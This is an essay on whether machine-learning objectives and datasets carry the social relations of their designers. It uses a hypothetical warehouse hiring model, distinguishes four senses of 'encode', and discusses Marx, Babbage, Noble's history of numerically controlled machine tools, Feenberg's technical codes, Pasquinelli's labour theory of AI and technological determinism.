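# Whether training objectives and datasets encode the social relations of those who design them

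## Objectives, datasets and what counts as a social trace

A machine-learning system is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The biggest influences on that behaviour are the dataset, which is the collection of examples, and the objective function, which is the quantity that training tries to maximise or minimise. The people who choose them work for firms, universities and governments, where they answer to employers, serve customers and compete with rivals. Sociologists, philosophers of technology and computer scientists disagree about how much those circumstances show up in the finished system.

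One school holds that machines embody the social relations under which people make them, so an objective or dataset reflects the interests of whoever had the power to choose it. Technological determinists hold that technology develops by its own logic, that efficiency and competition leave designers little to decide, and that society adapts to the result. Others treat a design as neutral until someone uses or interprets it.

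De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) offer a current version of the embodiment view in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*. Writing about models that support decisions in government and public policy, they argue that the choices inside objective functions are political and belong to stakeholders, not technicians. Against the neutrality view, *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) argues that no total and consistent model of the world exists, that several models are usually possible even for a single purpose, and that specific actors therefore design systems to suit their own purposes. This establishes that somebody chose, but most of the dispute is about whether the choice would have been different under another employer or in another kind of economy.

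### How a model is trained, and who chooses what

Suppose a company that runs a warehouse wants a model to rank job applicants. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015), prepared for the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, goes through the hiring case step by step. The warehouse and its numbers are invented, but the steps come largely from the testimony.

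The company wants "good" workers, but a computer cannot search for "good", so someone has to replace the word with a property that the company can measure, such as staying two years, parcels packed per hour, or the supervisor's yearly rating. Reasonable people will disagree about which property to use, and each can affect differently the groups that discrimination law protects. If the personnel manager picks staying two years, that choice comes before any data and creates a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters.

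The training examples are the company's records on 4,000 past employees. Each record has a label (1 if the person stayed two years, 0 if not) and some features, such as schooling, previous jobs and the distance from home to work. Someone decided how far back the records should go, and someone else decided which details to record, perhaps years before anybody thought of a model. Recruiters determined which people appear in the data, since the company has no outcomes for applicants it turned away. Labels can carry earlier judgements even more directly. If the manager had used past hiring decisions as labels, and the company had consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges, the model could have learned to reject them too, because, as Barocas and Selbst point out, the computer takes its training examples as ground truth.

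The training itself is arithmetic. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) describes machine learning as a set of tools for finding the formula that best describes a dataset. In the simplest case, the formula multiplies each feature by a number, called a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a prediction between 0 and 1. Suppose the formula gives 0.3 for an employee who stayed, whose label is 1. A common objective squares the gap between label and prediction, here (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49. The training procedure shifts every weight slightly to lower the average squared error over all 4,000 people, then repeats. After many rounds, the prediction for this employee might be 0.6 and the squared error 0.16. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the same principle in deep learning,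 where the weights are the strengths of connections between many layers of simple processing nodes.

An engineer chooses what counts as an error and how heavily to penalise each kind, even though nobody chooses the model's final weights. If a hiring model predicts whether applicants would stay, plain squared error penalises passing over someone who would have stayed as much as hiring someone who soon leaves. Suppose the engineer triples the penalty for the first mistake. For a group of applicants whom the features cannot tell apart, of whom a fraction q would stay, the prediction that minimises the error changes from q to 3q / (1 + 2q). When q = 0.25, the prediction rises from 0.25 to 0.5. If the company interviews everyone above 0.4, a threshold that is also a choice, the whole group goes from no interviews to all of them, on the same data.

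Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are built in several stages. Developers and data workers first collect and filter text from across the internet. In pre-training, the model learns to predict how text continues. Post-training then shapes how it answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". A model fresh from pre-training gave the name, then continued with stray web text about executive orders and plant breeders' rights. A post-trained model gave the name and the dates of office, then stopped.

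Lambert divides post-training into three methods. Developers can train the model on example questions with good answers. They can reward it for answers that a program can check, as in mathematics. Or they can pay people, called annotators, to compare responses, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response people prefer. The reward model's score then becomes the first model's objective, though Lambert calls it at best a proxy. People also choose who writes the examples, who compares the responses and on what instructions, and which tasks count as having a right answer. Few people can make these choices, since by Lambert's account groups building open models could not afford the $100,000 to $1 million budgets for such data. If the warehouse company adds a chatbot to its recruitment page, people at another firm will already have made most of these choices.

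### Social relations and individual prejudice

Social relations are relations of power, dependence and exchange between people, such as those between employer and worker or between firm and customer, that outlast the individuals in them. The idea owes much to Karl Marx. In *Wage Labour and Capital*, which Oregon State University reprints as *Marx on Wage Labor and Capital*, Marx wrote that a machine for spinning cotton becomes capital only under certain conditions. He also equated social relations with the relations of production taken together. The definition here is wider, since it also covers the relations between a state and its citizens or a laboratory and its funders, but it keeps the point about the spinning machine, that nobody could find the relation by taking the machine apart.

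Prejudice is an attitude that a particular person holds. One way to distinguish it from a social relation is to imagine replacing that person. If a personnel manager dislikes older workers and marks them down, a different manager would have left different records. But almost any manager in that job would define a good worker by what the company needs, because the company pays for the model, owns the records and can decline to hire. In a simpler case, a teacher grades on a curve. An essay's mark then depends on how everyone else wrote and on the rule that only a tenth of the class gets the top grade, so the essay's quality alone doesn't explain it. Haslanger's *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?* examines explanations that appeal to a person's place in a larger arrangement.

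The difference affects what a remedy can fix. Barocas and Selbst trace much of present inequality to unconscious bias, entrenched institutional routines and the lasting economic effects of past discrimination, none of which requires anyone to intend harm. The sociologist Zajko (2020), in *Conservative AI and social inequality*, goes further and argues that removing bias could leave class relations unchanged, because predatory lenders in a world without bias might target everyone equally.

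### Four meanings of "encode"

The claim that a design encodes social relations can mean at least four things. These are often true together, but the warehouse model can be set up so that any one of them is true without the others.

A design carries a *causal trace* of a relation if some feature of the design would have been different had the relation been different. Suppose supervisors' ratings in the warehouse records ran from one to ten until a larger firm bought the company and imposed its own personnel software, which uses a five-point scale. Without the takeover, the ratings would still run to ten, so the new scale is a causal trace of ownership. But many independent companies use five-point scales, so someone who saw only the data could not infer the takeover. The scale also doesn't help the parent firm stay in control, and it doesn't rank any outcome above another.

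A feature is *evidence* of a relation when it is more probable if the relation holds than if it does not. The higher the ratio of those two probabilities, the stronger the evidence. If the warehouse records are in Danish, a stranger can reasonably guess that unions bargain with the employer, since most employees in Denmark work under collective agreements. But the records would be in Danish even without the unions, and the language neither protects the unions' position nor expresses a priority.

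A feature is a *functional trace* if it helps to keep a social relation in place, whatever the feature's origin. Barocas and Selbst report that Evolv, a company that built tools to predict staff turnover, found commuting distance to be one of the best predictors. Evolv dropped it because American cities are segregated by race, so distance from work could also track race. If the warehouse company kept it, the model would help to keep people from a segregated district out of steady employment. But the feature is not evidence of segregation, because it would be there anyway. The payroll office recorded addresses to send letters, and long commutes wear people out in unsegregated cities too. The ranking of outcomes also comes from the objective, not from an input such as commuting distance.

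The last meaning is the *expression of a value*. The factor of three expresses a priority, that missing a good worker is worse than hiring a poor one. It would still express that priority if a student had copied it from a textbook exercise and trained the model on made-up applicants, and nobody had ever used the model. In that case, no employer's power over workers would have produced the priority, nobody could infer such power from it, and nobody's position would depend on it.

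A claim that an objective or dataset carries a social trace has to name the social relation and say what a different relation would have produced. The claim that a different society would have made different things is true of every object, including textbooks, so it isn't informative about machine learning. For example, one could test the claim that "had warehouse workers sat on the committee that chose the label, the model would have predicted injuries instead of resignations" by looking for companies where workers do sit on such committees.

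Real features are usually more mixed than these. A label that records whether a worker stayed two years reflects a priority that suits an employer who pays to replace leavers. Workers might well have chosen another label, and an outsider could guess who chose this one. If the model screens out people who would leave a bad job, it also takes some of the pressure off the company to improve the job. These claims need different evidence. Reading the objective is enough to identify the priority. The causal claim, that the label depends on who chose it, requires a comparison with designs made under other social relations. The functional claim, that the model relieves pressure on the company, requires studying what happens after the company starts using it.

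### Why bias needs a standard and a trace does not

Most research on these questions uses the word "bias". Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum divided bias in computer systems into three kinds in 1996, and Abeba Birhane's entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science still starts its account of the mature field from their division. *Preexisting* bias comes from social institutions and practices. In a hiring model, for example, the training data might include ratings from supervisors who underrated disabled workers. *Technical* bias comes from technical constraints, as when an application form has a fixed menu of qualifications and every foreign diploma ends up under "other". *Emergent* bias appears only in use. For example, a company might apply a model built on warehouse staff to office applicants, for whom a gap in employment means something else.

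Friedman and Nissenbaum reserved the word "bias" for systems that "systematically and unfairly discriminate" against some people in favour of others. By this definition, neither a systematic error with no unfair outcome nor a single unfair result is bias. Anyone who calls a model biased is therefore applying a standard of fairness, whether or not they state it. Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, say the word carries a silent "relative to", and cite a review in which 82% of 189 papers on bias in AI gave no working definition. Zajko finds two standards in common use, one where "biased" means inaccurate and one where it means undesirable. These can conflict. Barocas and Selbst (2014), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, argue that some of the useful regularities found by data mining are just existing patterns of exclusion and inequality, and a model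 that reproduces them may be accurate.

A trace can be identified without such a standard. Suppose the warehouse workers' union bargains for a rule that the model must ignore sick leave. The missing column is a causal trace of the union's power, whether an observer thinks the rule is fair, unfair or a waste of good data. Preexisting bias will often be a causal trace as well. Emergent bias may not be, since the harm may come entirely from the new setting rather than from the relations in which the designers worked.

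### Intention, interest and effect

An intention is what designers aim at, an interest is what benefits a group, and an effect is what the system does. Murray-Rust and colleagues similarly distinguish between the position of a language model's creators, the behaviour they intend for it and the behaviour it actually shows.

*Misaligned by Design* (2025) describes a medical case in which all three diverge. An engineer builds a system that gives advice about pneumonia based on chest X-rays. The engineer's idea of good advice could reflect the preferences of the doctors who use the system, the hospital that buys it or the software company that pays the engineer's salary. Suppose the engineer chooses one of these and sensibly weights the objective so that the more harmful mistake counts for more, much like the factor of three above. The weighting gives the right incentive for turning what the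 model has learned into advice. But it can also weaken the incentive to learn from the images, and the advice may end up worse by the measure the weighting was meant to improve. An observer who inferred a bad motive from the bad advice would be wrong about the engineer.

Conversely, good intentions do not prove that no interest is at work. De Unánue and Sobrino judge a model by whether using it produces the desired effects, and add that it is a political question *whose* desired effects these are. The personnel manager may sincerely want a stable and contented workforce, but the company still gains from lower turnover, and the objective leaves out the interest that an applicant from the far side of town has in the job. Employers could also hide deliberate discrimination behind an innocent-looking feature. Barocas and Selbst accept that this is technically possible, but expect unintended discrimination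 to be far more common and easier to overlook. The two can be impossible to tell apart from the outside, because a company that never thought about what commuting distance correlates with may be running the same model on the same applicants as one that found out and kept the feature for that reason.

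## The case that machines embody the relations under which they are made

The idea that machines carry traces of the society that made them is much older than machine learning. In *Capital* (1867), Marx compared old tools to fossil bones. He thought that just as bones show what an extinct animal was like, tools show how far labour had developed and "the social relations within which men work". The philosopher of science Pasquinelli applies this passage to machine learning in *The Automation of General Intelligence* (2023), and thinks that machine learning models also encode social relations. But the best evidence for the idea comes from factories, where historians can look up who chose a machine, who paid for it and what else was available.

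### From divided work to machines

Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed some of the first mechanical computers, also wrote a popular manual on factories, *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832). *Vectors for Workers* (Pasquinelli, 2025), a lecture on theories of automation, quotes Babbage's explanation of how the division of labour saves money and leads to machines.

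Suppose a locksmith takes an hour to make a key and earns 12 pence an hour. Only ten minutes of the job, fitting the teeth to the lock, requires a locksmith. The other fifty minutes are sawing, drilling and polishing, which a labourer could do for 3 pence an hour. If the owner gives that part to labourers, each key costs 2 pence of skilled work and 2½ pence of unskilled work, for a total of 4½ pence instead of 12. Babbage argued that an owner who divides a job can buy exactly as much skill as each part requires. The labour theorist Harry Braverman later named this the Babbage principle.

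Dividing the job also makes it easier to mechanise. A labourer who drills the same hole in every key uses one tool and one motion, and a clamp and a guide can hold a drill to that motion. Once sawing, drilling and polishing each need only a simple tool, someone can connect the tools to a single source of power, which is how Babbage defined a machine. The machine's parts follow the sequence of jobs that the owner laid out. If locksmiths had kept doing the whole job, the owner might have bought them better files instead of a machine.

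The same steps work for arithmetic. The French mathematician Gaspard de Prony applied Adam Smith's division of labour to the calculation of logarithm tables, and Babbage tried to build Prony's method into a machine called the Difference Engine. In a table of squares, for example, the numbers 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 have gaps of 3, 5, 7 and 9, and each gap is 2 more than the one before. The next gap is therefore 9 + 2 = 11, and the next square is 25 + 11 = 36. A mathematician has to find the pattern, but after that anyone who can add, or a set of toothed wheels, can continue the table.

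Marx adopted much of this. In his *Grundrisse* notebooks, he wrote that the division of labour makes workers' operations increasingly mechanical, until a mechanism can take the workers' place. Omodeo, in *The Social Dialectics of AI*, points out that Marx also reversed Babbage's perspective, which was the master's, by regarding labour as the real, collective inventor of machines. In *Capital*, Marx added that machinery is the most powerful weapon for suppressing strikes, and that one could write a whole history of inventions made since 1830 for the sole purpose of arming capital against workers' revolts.

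The claim about form and the claim about motives need separate evidence. An owner could copy the division of labour into a machine when there is no labour dispute, or break a strike with a machine that works as no worker ever did. Many machines are like this. A sewing machine, for example, locks two threads together, which a tailor sewing by hand doesn't do. Babbage was careful to write only that the division of labour "suggests" machinery.

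### Two ways to automate a machine tool

The historian David Noble complained that radicals took the social origins of technology for granted, though hardly anyone had shown them in detail. He tried to do so for automatic machine tools in *Social choice in machine design* (1979) and, at book length, in *Forces of Production* (1984, reissued in 2011). Machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, cut metal into shape, and industry needs them to make all its other machines. Traditionally a skilled machinist controlled the tool with cranks and levers, watching, listening and feeling for trouble.

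After the Second World War, engineers knew roughly how to make a machine follow electrical signals, because wartime systems for aiming guns did something similar. It was harder to record on tape the knowledge of how to make a part.

General Electric, the toolmaker Gisholt and a few smaller firms found the first workable solution, *record-playback*, in 1946 and 1947. A machinist made one part in the ordinary way while the system recorded the machine's movements on magnetic tape. Playing back the tape repeated the movements and produced identical parts. To make a different part, the firm needed the machinist again to record a new tape.

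*Numerical control* started from the blueprint and did not require a machinist to make the part first. A programmer turned the blueprint into a mathematical description of the part, then into a path for the cutting tool along as many as five axes, and finally into hundreds or thousands of instructions. The tape held these as a numerical code, which the controls translated into electrical signals.

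Companies developed record-playback in the hope of selling it, whereas numerical control had the support of the US Air Force. John Parsons, who manufactured helicopter rotor blades in Michigan, persuaded the Air Force to back the idea in 1949 and subcontracted most of the research to MIT, which demonstrated a working milling machine three years later. By 1959 the military had spent at least $62 million on developing and spreading the technology. Toolmakers were slow to follow, and at first only Giddings and Lewis was interested enough to invest its own money. In 1955, when the only complete machine was in the MIT laboratory, the Air Force undertook to buy, install and maintain more than 100 of the machines in its contractors' factories, and to pay the contractors for learning to use them.

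The Air Force shaped the software too. It wanted a standard programming language that could handle five axes and let factories exchange work quickly, for instance after an enemy attack. APT, which the engineer Douglas Ross devised at MIT, could do this, but it required large computers and highly skilled programmers. Many aircraft plants already had their own languages, which were less flexible but easier to use and known to work. Their senior managers imposed APT anyway, because they wanted Air Force contracts. According to Noble, this held back simpler languages for a decade and deprived firms that couldn't afford APT of government work.

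Those smaller firms might have done well with record-playback, which needed no programmers or computers and could work to within a thousandth of an inch, like numerical control. But Giddings and Lewis bought Gisholt and shelved its record-playback system, and General Electric never really marketed its own.

Noble concedes that there were ordinary reasons to prefer numerical control to record-playback. Record-playback couldn't produce the complicated four- and five-axis parts that the Air Force wanted. Numerical control promised larger savings on labour and on the templates and clamps that machinists used, and the subsidies attracted manufacturers. But Noble concludes that the defects of record-playback were "conceptual, not technical", because it left machinists in control of production and the larger firms wanted that control for management.

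Machinists had power to lose because they set the speed of their machines. They could hold back output to protect their piece rates or make the available work last, which Noble calls pacing. In 1946 machinists led the biggest strike in General Electric's history, and soon afterwards the company began a secret automation project. Someone who saw a demonstration of record-playback told the engineers, "Give us something that will do what we say, not what we do." A General Electric engineer central to both systems told Noble that record-playback left the machinist in charge of speeds, cuts and output while numerical control put management in charge, and asked why management shouldn't be.

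This is good evidence of what some of the people involved wanted, but weaker evidence that their wish decided the outcome. If labour relations had been excellent, the Air Force would still have wanted five-axis parts and would probably still have paid for numerical control. It is less clear whether record-playback would then have survived alongside it for simpler jobs. *The politics of programming* recounts that *Specialmatic*, another system that machinists could program at the machine, also failed while Air Force money was going to MIT. Both failures fit Noble's explanation, but they also fit the simpler one that nobody could compete with the subsidy. Noble emphasises control because other accounts usually leave it out, which is a good reason to write about it but not evidence of how much it mattered.

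The simpler explanation is also a social one, since it rests on the relation between the Air Force and its suppliers, so it doesn't support technological determinism. The evidence that this relation shaped the technology is excellent. A different customer would have had less reason to insist on five axes, and perhaps APT would not have been developed. APT is a clear causal trace of dependence on a military customer, while the disappearance of record-playback is a plausible but less certain trace of the conflict between managers and machinists.

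### What happened on the shop floor

James Fallows reviewed *Forces of Production* in The New York Review of Books in 1984, and B. Kuttner, the president of a tool company in Ann Arbor, wrote in to object. In Kuttner's trade, tool and die making, 90 percent of workshops had fewer than fifty employees and more than half had fewer than ten. Kuttner cited the toolmakers' association's estimate that about 90 percent of numerically controlled machines were in such "job shops". The shops had bought them because skilled handwork was economical only for batches smaller than about 50 parts, and special-purpose machines only for batches larger than about 2,000, while numerical control suited everything in between. Kuttner had never seen a switch to numerical control succeed without an experienced machinist in charge, who now also planned how to remove the metal, and so considered it the opposite of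 deskilling.

Fallows had praised Noble's history but found the claims about deskilling less persuasive. He agreed that the machines could make small shops more flexible. But a 1983 survey by the trade journal *American Machinist* contradicted Kuttner's numbers. Plants with more than a hundred employees had 60 percent of all machine tools and 60 percent of the numerically controlled ones. Fallows thought any other pattern would have been surprising, because the machines were at first so expensive that companies used them only with Air Force money.

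Yet the two percentages are equal, so a machine tool in a large plant was no more likely to have numerical control than one in a small plant. If the early advantage of large firms had lasted, their share of the new machines would probably have been well above 60 percent. The survey refutes Kuttner's 90 percent, unless that figure included job shops inside large factories. But it also suggests that numerical control no longer favoured large firms as it had in Noble's account. Fallows added that the smallest firms were increasing their share and that Kuttner's experience might become more typical.

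Kuttner's experience counts against the claim that the machine takes control away from machinists wherever it is used. But neither letter offers much evidence about why numerical control won in the 1950s, because a design can arise from one social relation and later be useful to people in quite another.

Noble had reported much the same about large factories. Managers expected to put unskilled workers on the machines, but many soon changed their minds because drills wandered, cutters wore down, programs contained mistakes and a crash was expensive. Operators also continued to hold down the pace of work. In some shops they kept the speed dial at 70 percent of the programmed rate, and managers responded by writing programs at 130 percent. If the operators left the dial at 70 percent, the machine ran at 0.7 × 1.3 = 0.91 of the speed management had originally wanted. Some managers locked the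 dials, and then had trouble getting usable parts.

The choice of system still affected workers. Noble cites a 1968 British study in which machinists kept both their old pay scale and control over the whole process only where the firm used record-playback or a similar system that they programmed by plugging in wires.

Noble's most useful comparison is between two factories that used later machines, which had on-board computers and allowed operators to edit programs on the spot. At General Electric's factory in Lynn, Massachusetts, managers forbade operators to do this and often locked the controls. At a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, which had about as many employees, similar products and the same types of machine, operators routinely did all the editing. The Norwegian metalworkers' union had hired its own computer researchers in 1971 and had since won agreements giving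 it a right to take part in decisions about technology.

Kongsberg turned out differently from Lynn, so the design of the machines was not enough to put managers in charge. At Lynn, a lock, a rule and a system of job grades kept operators out, and the Norwegians did not have to accept any of these. Noble concludes that social relations determine production technology twice, first when people design and install it and again when workers and managers struggle over its use. This conclusion is more modest than the claim that machines embody social relations, and the evidence supports it better.

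### A worse machine that broke a union

Numerical control had real technical advantages, so it is hard to tell how much the wish for control contributed to its adoption. *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), by the political theorist Langdon Winner, describes a clearer case. In the 1880s Cyrus McCormick II installed new pneumatic moulding machines in a Chicago factory that made grain reapers. The machines, operated by unskilled workers, produced worse castings at a higher cost than the old process. But they allowed McCormick, who was fighting the iron moulders' union, to get rid of the skilled men who had organised it. He stopped using the machines after three years, by which time the union was gone.

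The conflict with the union can explain why McCormick bought these machines, but efficiency in the ordinary sense of good castings at a low price can't. This leaves open whether labour conflict influenced the machines' design. The machines also didn't last. An employer may put up with bad castings long enough to win a fight, but over decades competition tends to remove machines that are simply worse. A theory of how machines embody social relations therefore has to cover the ones that work well.

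### How an interest becomes a technical standard

Andrew Feenberg, a philosopher of technology who draws on Marx and on sociological studies of invention, offers a theory of how machines embody the relations under which they are made. In *Transforming Technology*, his dispute with determinism is over whether technical progress could have led to several results. If it could have, choosing between them is a political matter.

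Feenberg's argument for alternatives is that technical requirements *underdetermine* design, meaning that they rule out many designs but usually leave more than one. The remaining designs do roughly the same job and suit different groups. Efficiency doesn't settle the choice, because it compares what comes out of a process with what goes in, and people first have to agree on what to count. A machine that makes 100 parts a day and ruins its operators' wrists is more efficient than one that makes 95 and does not, unless somebody counts the wrists. (Machine learning has its own version of this, since quite different models can be equally accurate.)

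Once a group has got its way, engineers write the choice into standards, specifications and training courses. Feenberg calls the result a *technical code*, a social interest built into what counts as a sound technical solution. APT shows how this could happen. It was first developed to meet the Air Force's needs, and some aircraft plants resisted it because their own languages worked. A few years later, toolmakers had adapted their equipment to APT and contractors had to use it. A programmer who recommended it then was giving good technical advice, and needn't have had any opinion about the Air Force. Philosophers now also apply the term to machine learning. In Cressman's *The Necessity of Critique* (2022), a collection of essays on Feenberg, Marit de Jong and Robert Prey write about recommender systems and "the technical code of behaviorism".

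In *Critical Constructivism*, Feenberg accepts that engineers generally base their decisions on efficiency and technical knowledge, but argues that these decisions can be both rational and biased. The argument depends on the idea of *formal bias*, which, unlike prejudice, can exist when everyone applies a neutral rule correctly, because the arrangement in which they apply it favours one side.

The original example is Marx's account of wages. *The Rational Critique of Rationality* says that people in a modern economy exchange money for goods or labour of equivalent value. Workers receive the market price of their time, so they aren't cheated, but the owners become rich and the workers don't. The bias comes from who owns the factory before the bargaining starts. A hiring model that applied one formula to all applicants could be biased in the same way if the employer alone had decided what the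 formula should predict. This bias could exist even if the formula had no error to correct.

Feenberg's concept of *operational autonomy* is especially relevant to objective functions. Managers have this autonomy when they can make technical decisions without answering to the people affected, and their decisions tend to preserve their own power. Schools used to depend on teachers' judgement of whether pupils were learning, so administrators had to consult them. When governments redefined the goal as test scores and rankings, administrators could pursue it without consulting teachers. Turning a purpose into a number changes who can pursue it, even if the number is a fair measure. Feenberg is writing about institutions, but anyone who writes an objective function also turns a purpose into a number.

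The hardest fact for this theory to explain is that Soviet factories had much the same top-down control as capitalist ones. If social relations shape technology, a different society should have produced different machines. Feenberg answers that the Soviets adopted Western machines and management methods instead of developing their own, and that the relations built into these came with them. This may well be correct, but determinists also expect factories everywhere to look alike, so the resemblance doesn't favour either theory. Testing them against each other would require a society that industrialised without copying another, and it is hard to think of one. Kongsberg comes closest in Noble's evidence, but only the use of the machines differed there, not their design.

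Underdetermination is also not enough to establish a technical code. Even when several designs would have worked, the one adopted may have won because of an early lead, habit or luck rather than a social interest. Feenberg's argument makes a social explanation possible, but showing that it is true of a particular machine requires evidence of the kind Noble looked for in archives and interviews.

### Pasquinelli's extension to AI

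Pasquinelli's 2023 text is the concluding chapter of *The Eye of the Master*, a history that traces AI back to Babbage's workshop. Its main thesis is a labour theory of automation, in which inventors base the design of machines on how people already divide and organise their work. The 2025 lecture places this among four kinds of theory and looks for a counterpart to each in present-day AI.

| Theory | What explains automation | Counterpart in AI |
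|---|---|---|
| Labour | The division of labour gives machines their form | Models that imitate patterns of work across society |
| Metric | Techniques for measuring work turn into machines | Statistics that psychologists developed for mental tests |
| Value | Owners select the technologies that increase profit | "Vector capital", a measure of accumulated knowledge |
| Standpoint | Workers' resistance pushes owners to automate | Online piecework, or "microwork", and resistance to it |

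The four theories are compatible, and Pasquinelli wants to combine them. Numerical control could illustrate all four. Managers had tried for decades to break machining into prescribed steps, and they hoped to use the length of the tape to set pay rates. Large firms expected to save on labour, and strikes gave them a reason to adopt the technology quickly.

A *metric* theory explains machines by the instruments that came before them. Employers used clocks to measure working time, and Babbage later used clockwork to calculate. For AI, the important instrument is the mental test. In the early twentieth century, psychologists such as Charles Spearman developed statistical methods for reducing people's results on many tests to a few underlying quantities, including one that Spearman called general intelligence. Schools and the US army used such tests to rank people. Frank Rosenblatt had trained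 as a psychologist and knew these methods. In 1957 he invented the perceptron, an ancestor of today's neural networks. It took in an image from a camera with 400 light sensors, combined the signals in intermediate units and sorted the image into one of two classes. Pasquinelli argues that Rosenblatt took the mathematics of mental testing and applied it to visual patterns instead of people.

For the *value* theory, Pasquinelli cites research on why British mills switched from water power to steam in the nineteenth century. On this account, owners chose steam because it let them move their factories near towns and keep workers to a strict timetable, even though it was neither cheaper nor more productive. The case resembles McCormick's, except that steam remained in use.

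The counterpart in AI is less convincing. Pasquinelli defines vector capital as the ratio of a model's parameters (its adjustable weights) to the size of its dataset. Capital in Marx's sense is a relation between people, but this ratio stays the same when that relation changes. A model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion words of training text would have a ratio of 0.05, even if a public library had built it and given it away.

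*Standpoint* theories start from the people affected by a technology. Examples include Marx's remark about inventions as weapons against revolt and the Italian Marxist Mario Tronti's view that workers' struggles come first and capitalist development follows. In AI, Pasquinelli points to the people who do small online tasks for pay, many of them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform, which played a large part in making ImageNet, a famous collection of labelled photographs. Pasquinelli also suggests that AI serves to neutralise recent protest movements and the aspirations of knowledge workers. This is a claim about motives, and the lecture doesn't support it with the kind of evidence Noble collected at General Electric.

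### Does AI copy the division of labour?

Of the four theories, the labour theory makes the most ambitious claim about design. Pasquinelli argues that the form of AI follows the division of labour. This goes further than the undisputed point that AI companies train their models on the products of labour, such as books, photographs, computer code and paid annotators' answers. The 2023 text calls statistical models "homologous" to industrial machines because both imitate an external arrangement of "space, time, relations, and operations". The lecture describes a "structural isomorphism" between labour, automation and the commodity, and concludes that the constitution of AI is the global division of labour.

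Published reviews disagree about whether *The Eye of the Master* establishes this. In *Marc Kohlbry reviews The Eye of the Master* (2024), Kohlbry objects that the history of the perceptron doesn't concretely explain how social relations of production drive the development of AI. Kohlbry thinks a history from below would have shown how the division of labour in particular workplaces served as a pattern for particular techniques. The book's second half instead covers cybernetics, brain science and the economist Friedrich Hayek, and Kohlbry reads it as acknowledging that the form of AI comes from artificial neural networks.

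Omodeo is much more sympathetic and thinks the book's argument succeeds, but retells a history that raises the same difficulty. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who proposed the first mathematical model of a neural network in 1943, interpreted nerve cells by analogy with the electrical circuits of the engineer Claude Shannon. Interest in pattern recognition came from the psychology of perception, and Rosenblatt's statistics came from mental testing. Circuits, perception and tests all have social histories, and the history of testing involves a good deal of ranking and exclusion. But none of them is a division of labour like that of Babbage's workshop, where one can match the parts of the machine to jobs that people used to do.

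In *Beyond the Schism of Value Form and Labor Form in AI Studies*, Pasquinelli (2024) replied to Kohlbry that the book was never meant as a study of workplaces, and restated the theory that technology develops by capturing the form of the division of labour. Pasquinelli also criticised other Marxists for arguing from resemblance, such as the philosopher Alfred Sohn-Rethel, who connected the abstractions of Greek philosophy with the first coins by arguing that money and thought had a similar form. Pasquinelli accepted that scholars often begin a hypothesis with such an analogy, but said that they don't usually build a thesis on one. This standard is sensible, and it is hard to see how the "structural isomorphism" of the lecture a year later could meet it.

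Engineers choose a neural network's architecture, the arrangement of its layers and connections, before training sets its weights. A more direct test of the claim would be to train the same architecture on the records of two societies, one in which nurses prescribe drugs and one in which only doctors do. The two models would probably make different predictions about who signs a prescription. That difference would result from how each society divides medical work, but it would be entirely in the weights, because the architecture was the same. Engineers could also train that architecture on the positions of stars, which do not depend on human labour.

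Pasquinelli's own observations support this reading. The 2023 text contrasts a loom or a lathe, which embodies one fixed division of labour, with a machine-learning model, which can adapt to almost any set of tasks. The same type of model can steer a robot arm, translate a sentence or describe a picture. Pasquinelli takes this flexibility as a sign that machine learning has automated automation itself. But if the same form can embody any division of labour, we can't identify which one it embodies from the form alone.

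So the fact that people's work trained a model does not show that its architecture copies how they divide their work. A narrower version of Babbage's argument does hold for some datasets. To get millions of photographs labelled online, someone has to divide the job into tasks so small that a stranger can do one in seconds, such as naming the object in a picture. Each task consists of a standard input and a standard answer, which is what a learning procedure needs. Dividing the work produced the examples from which a machine could learn to do it, much as drilling identical holes prepared the way for a mechanical drill.

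Record-playback is in some ways a closer ancestor of machine learning than numerical control is. In both record-playback and machine learning, a machine acquires a skill from a record of people exercising it, so no engineer has to write the skill out as instructions. On the shop floor, record-playback left machinists with more power because a tape could only repeat a part a machinist had already made. A learned model can often handle cases that were not in its examples, so an employer may have less need to return to the people who supplied those examples. Whether workers keep any control then depends on who owns the recordings and who decides what the model should learn from them.

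## The case that technology follows its own logic

Technological determinists doubt that it matters for long who decides what a model should learn. If one company trains its models towards a poor objective, a rival will eventually find a better one and take its customers. On this view, other people would soon have made the same choices as the actual designers.

The position combines two claims. The *path claim* is that nature and existing knowledge fix the path technology takes, so different societies would build much the same machines in much the same order. The *adaptation claim* is that societies reorganise themselves around whatever machines are built. The sociologist MacKenzie (1984), in *Marx and the Machine*, points out that anyone who calls technology the prime mover of history needs both claims, because a prime mover can't have a social cause.

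The claim that nature determines a technology's design and the claim that workplaces adapt to the technology can each be true without the other. Aircraft plants adapted to APT, for example, but the Air Force's requirements, not nature, had shaped the language. The factories at Lynn and Kongsberg organised work differently around the same types of machine, which counts against the adaptation claim but doesn't show whether anyone could have designed the machines differently.

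Only the path claim directly conflicts with the idea that designs carry social relations. If it were true of objective functions, a company would have arrived at the same objective under any owner, so the objective could not be a causal trace of ownership. It could still be a functional trace, since a design that physics made necessary might also help keep an employer in charge. The adaptation claim concerns what happens after a machine exists, so someone who believes that machines embody social relations can accept it.

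### Heilbroner's fixed sequence

In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Heilbroner (1967) defended a moderate version of both claims. He argued that technology develops along a set path, so a society can't reach the steam-mill before the hand-mill, or nuclear power before it has mastered electricity. The argument applies only to societies that want to develop technologies of production, and he accepted that many have not wanted to.

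Inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, which suggests that they are working along one frontier of knowledge. Most advances are also small. Nobody experimented with electricity in 1500 or tried to get power from the atom in 1700. Heilbroner thought that many scientists could roughly predict what technology would be able to do 25 or even 50 years ahead, which would be difficult if inventions arrived at random.

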